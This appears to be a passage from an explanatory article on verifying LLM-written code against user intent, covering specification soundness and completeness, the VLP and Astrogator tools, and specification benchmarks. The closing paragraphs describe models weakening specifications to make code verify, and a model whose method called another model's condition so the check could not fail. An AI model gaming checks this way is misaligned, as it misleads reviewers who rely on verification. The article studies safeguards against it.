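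Yuan and colleagues then ran VLP on 1,140 general programming tasks and on 30 finance papers whose methods the models had to code. VLP raised the share of programs that passed every test from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. It did better than TiCoder and two other methods that consult the user. Removing the links between request and code lowered GPT-5.4's result on the harder general tasks from 91.9% to 72.3%, so directing attention to the right passage accounts for much of the benefit.

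In these large tests, however, a language model played the user. It could only answer the questions put to it, but it had the reference solution, which no real user has. The test with people had eight participants, half of them with little programming experience, and eight tasks that the initial code had failed. Each method received only 16 attempts. VLP's success rate in this test fell between its two rates with the simulated user, and participants rated it the most helpful for finding mismatches.

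The number of questions could become a burden. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked about 9 questions per general task and 86 per finance task. Roughly a third of the general-task questions and 45% of the finance questions led to no change in the code. The researchers also didn't separately test whether the English accurately describes the code. They rely on the fixed rules to ensure this, which is reasonable for a condition or a loop but less so for the passages that a model writes.

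A faithful translation of code into prose can still be useless to a reader. For example, the program that reads its moves from a 256-digit number would become an accurate sentence about looking up a digit. For complicated algorithms, VLP instead asks the model to state properties that the result must have, which is a small step towards a specification, and the user reviews those properties.

### Soundness and completeness of a specification

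A verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. If the proof succeeds, the two agree on every input. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can decide this for all programs, but verification works for many. The specification itself may still be wrong, and two measures describe how.

A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns both into measures based on tests. Write φ(*x*, *y*) for "the specification accepts output *y* for input *x*", and take a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*:

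- The specification is sound on these tests if φ(*i*, *o*) holds for every one of them.
- To measure completeness, replace each correct output with several wrong ones. The score is the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 specified a method that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice in the result. A verifier had proved GPT-4's program correct against the specification, and human reviewers had labelled the specification "strong".

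For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct result is 4, 5. The specification accepts this result, so it is sound on this test. It rejects the wrong result 6, which isn't in the second list, but accepts 4 alone and 5 alone because each appears in both lists and neither repeats. It would also accept an empty result. It rejected three of the five wrong outputs tested, which gives a completeness score of 0.6.

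The specification requires the result to contain only common elements, but doesn't require it to contain all of them. Changing the condition to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" corrects this. A result containing only 4 then fails because 5 is missing.

The Tit for Two Tats example has the same problem. Taken literally, "defect only after two defections in a row" means that if the program defects, the opponent's last two moves were defections. This specification rejects the faulty line, which defects after D C D, but accepts a program that always cooperates. Flipping the correct move after each of the eight three-move histories gives eight wrong outputs. The literal specification accepts two of them, cooperation after C D D and after D D D, so its completeness is 75%. Stating the rule with "if and only if" raises completeness to 100%.

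Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the human labels, but at least three specifications labelled strong were too weak. Some tests were also wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. The scores depend on the choice of tests and wrong outputs. If every wrong output in the first example had contained a number from outside the lists, the flawed specification would have scored 1. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) also uses test cases to check specifications, and finds the tests effective at revealing incomplete specifications.

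### A verifier for configuration programs

Astrogator shows roughly how well a verifier can separate correct programs from incorrect ones in a narrow field. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which was built for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The specification is a query in a restricted language that resembles English, so a user who can't read Ansible can confirm it. Astrogator then analyzes the program, using symbols for unknown values such as the contents of a file, and checks whether the result satisfies the query.

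Six models wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks, such as copying a file or creating a user. The researchers ran the programs on virtual machines to determine which were correct, then compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 | 57 | 334 |
| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 | 926 |

Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. However, a simple trial run would have exposed 643 of the incorrect programs, which contained syntax errors, crashed or never finished. The other 283 ran but did the wrong thing. If all 70 of the incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted were in this second group, it caught only 75% of that group.

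Of the 70 programs, 49 came from one task: copying a file from one place to another on a remote machine. They copied a file from the controlling computer instead. Astrogator accepted them on the assumption that the two files had the same contents, and its output listed that assumption for the user to confirm or reject. Other programs were supposed to create a file only if it didn't exist, but they also overwrote existing files. The verifier accepted these programs because the query didn't forbid extra actions.

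Most of the 57 wrongly rejected programs used an acceptable variant that the researchers hadn't recorded, such as a setting with quotation marks around its value. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of a gap. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) makes the same point about Dafny, where a correct program can fail to verify because it lacks the intermediate statements the proof needs.

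The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, so the 83% and 92% figures measure only the comparison between specification and program, not the step from a person's words to the specification. The researchers also expect the approach to suit specialised languages better than Python, where a readable query language would either cover too little or fill up with technical detail.

### Whether the specification states the strategy

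With a proof, a reviewer has to check the specification instead of the program. For example, given a proof that the program with the 256-digit table plays Tit for Two Tats, a reviewer would not have to decode the digits, but would still have to decide whether the specification matches the strategy. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle that.

Models can already carry out substantial proofs. According to Lahiri, the VeriStruct system verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, including linked lists and hash maps. The specifications are less dependable. Amster and colleagues report that Bursuc and colleagues manually reviewed the specifications in their 2025 benchmark for verified programming and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the task. In the Dafny part of Amster and colleagues' own collection,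 all 182 pairs whose specification did not match the requirement still passed the verifier.

Newer benchmarks are meant to score the specification as well as the proof. Amster and colleagues describe two, CLEVER and Verina. In CLEVER, the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one, while Verina measures the specification's soundness and completeness against a reference. Both need an existing correct specification, which nobody has when a model has just invented a strategy. Success rates on these benchmarks also measure how often models get from a problem text to verified code, so they would apply to stated strategies only if the strategies were as precise as the problem texts.

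A model under pressure to produce verified code may also weaken the specification, because code is easier to verify against a weaker one. According to Amster and colleagues, the AlphaVerus system guards against this by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification. For the literal version of Tit for Two Tats, "always cooperate" would be such a program, and finding it would show that the specification leaves out the punishment.

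Writing the specification and the program separately is another safeguard, but it works only if neither relies on the other. In one of Maji's configurations, the check succeeded for 13 of 91 documents. In one of those 13, the model assigned to determine who qualified for the trial had written a method that called the other model's condition. The verifier had to accept the method because it could never disagree with the condition. Maji found the shortcut by searching the code for the condition's name.
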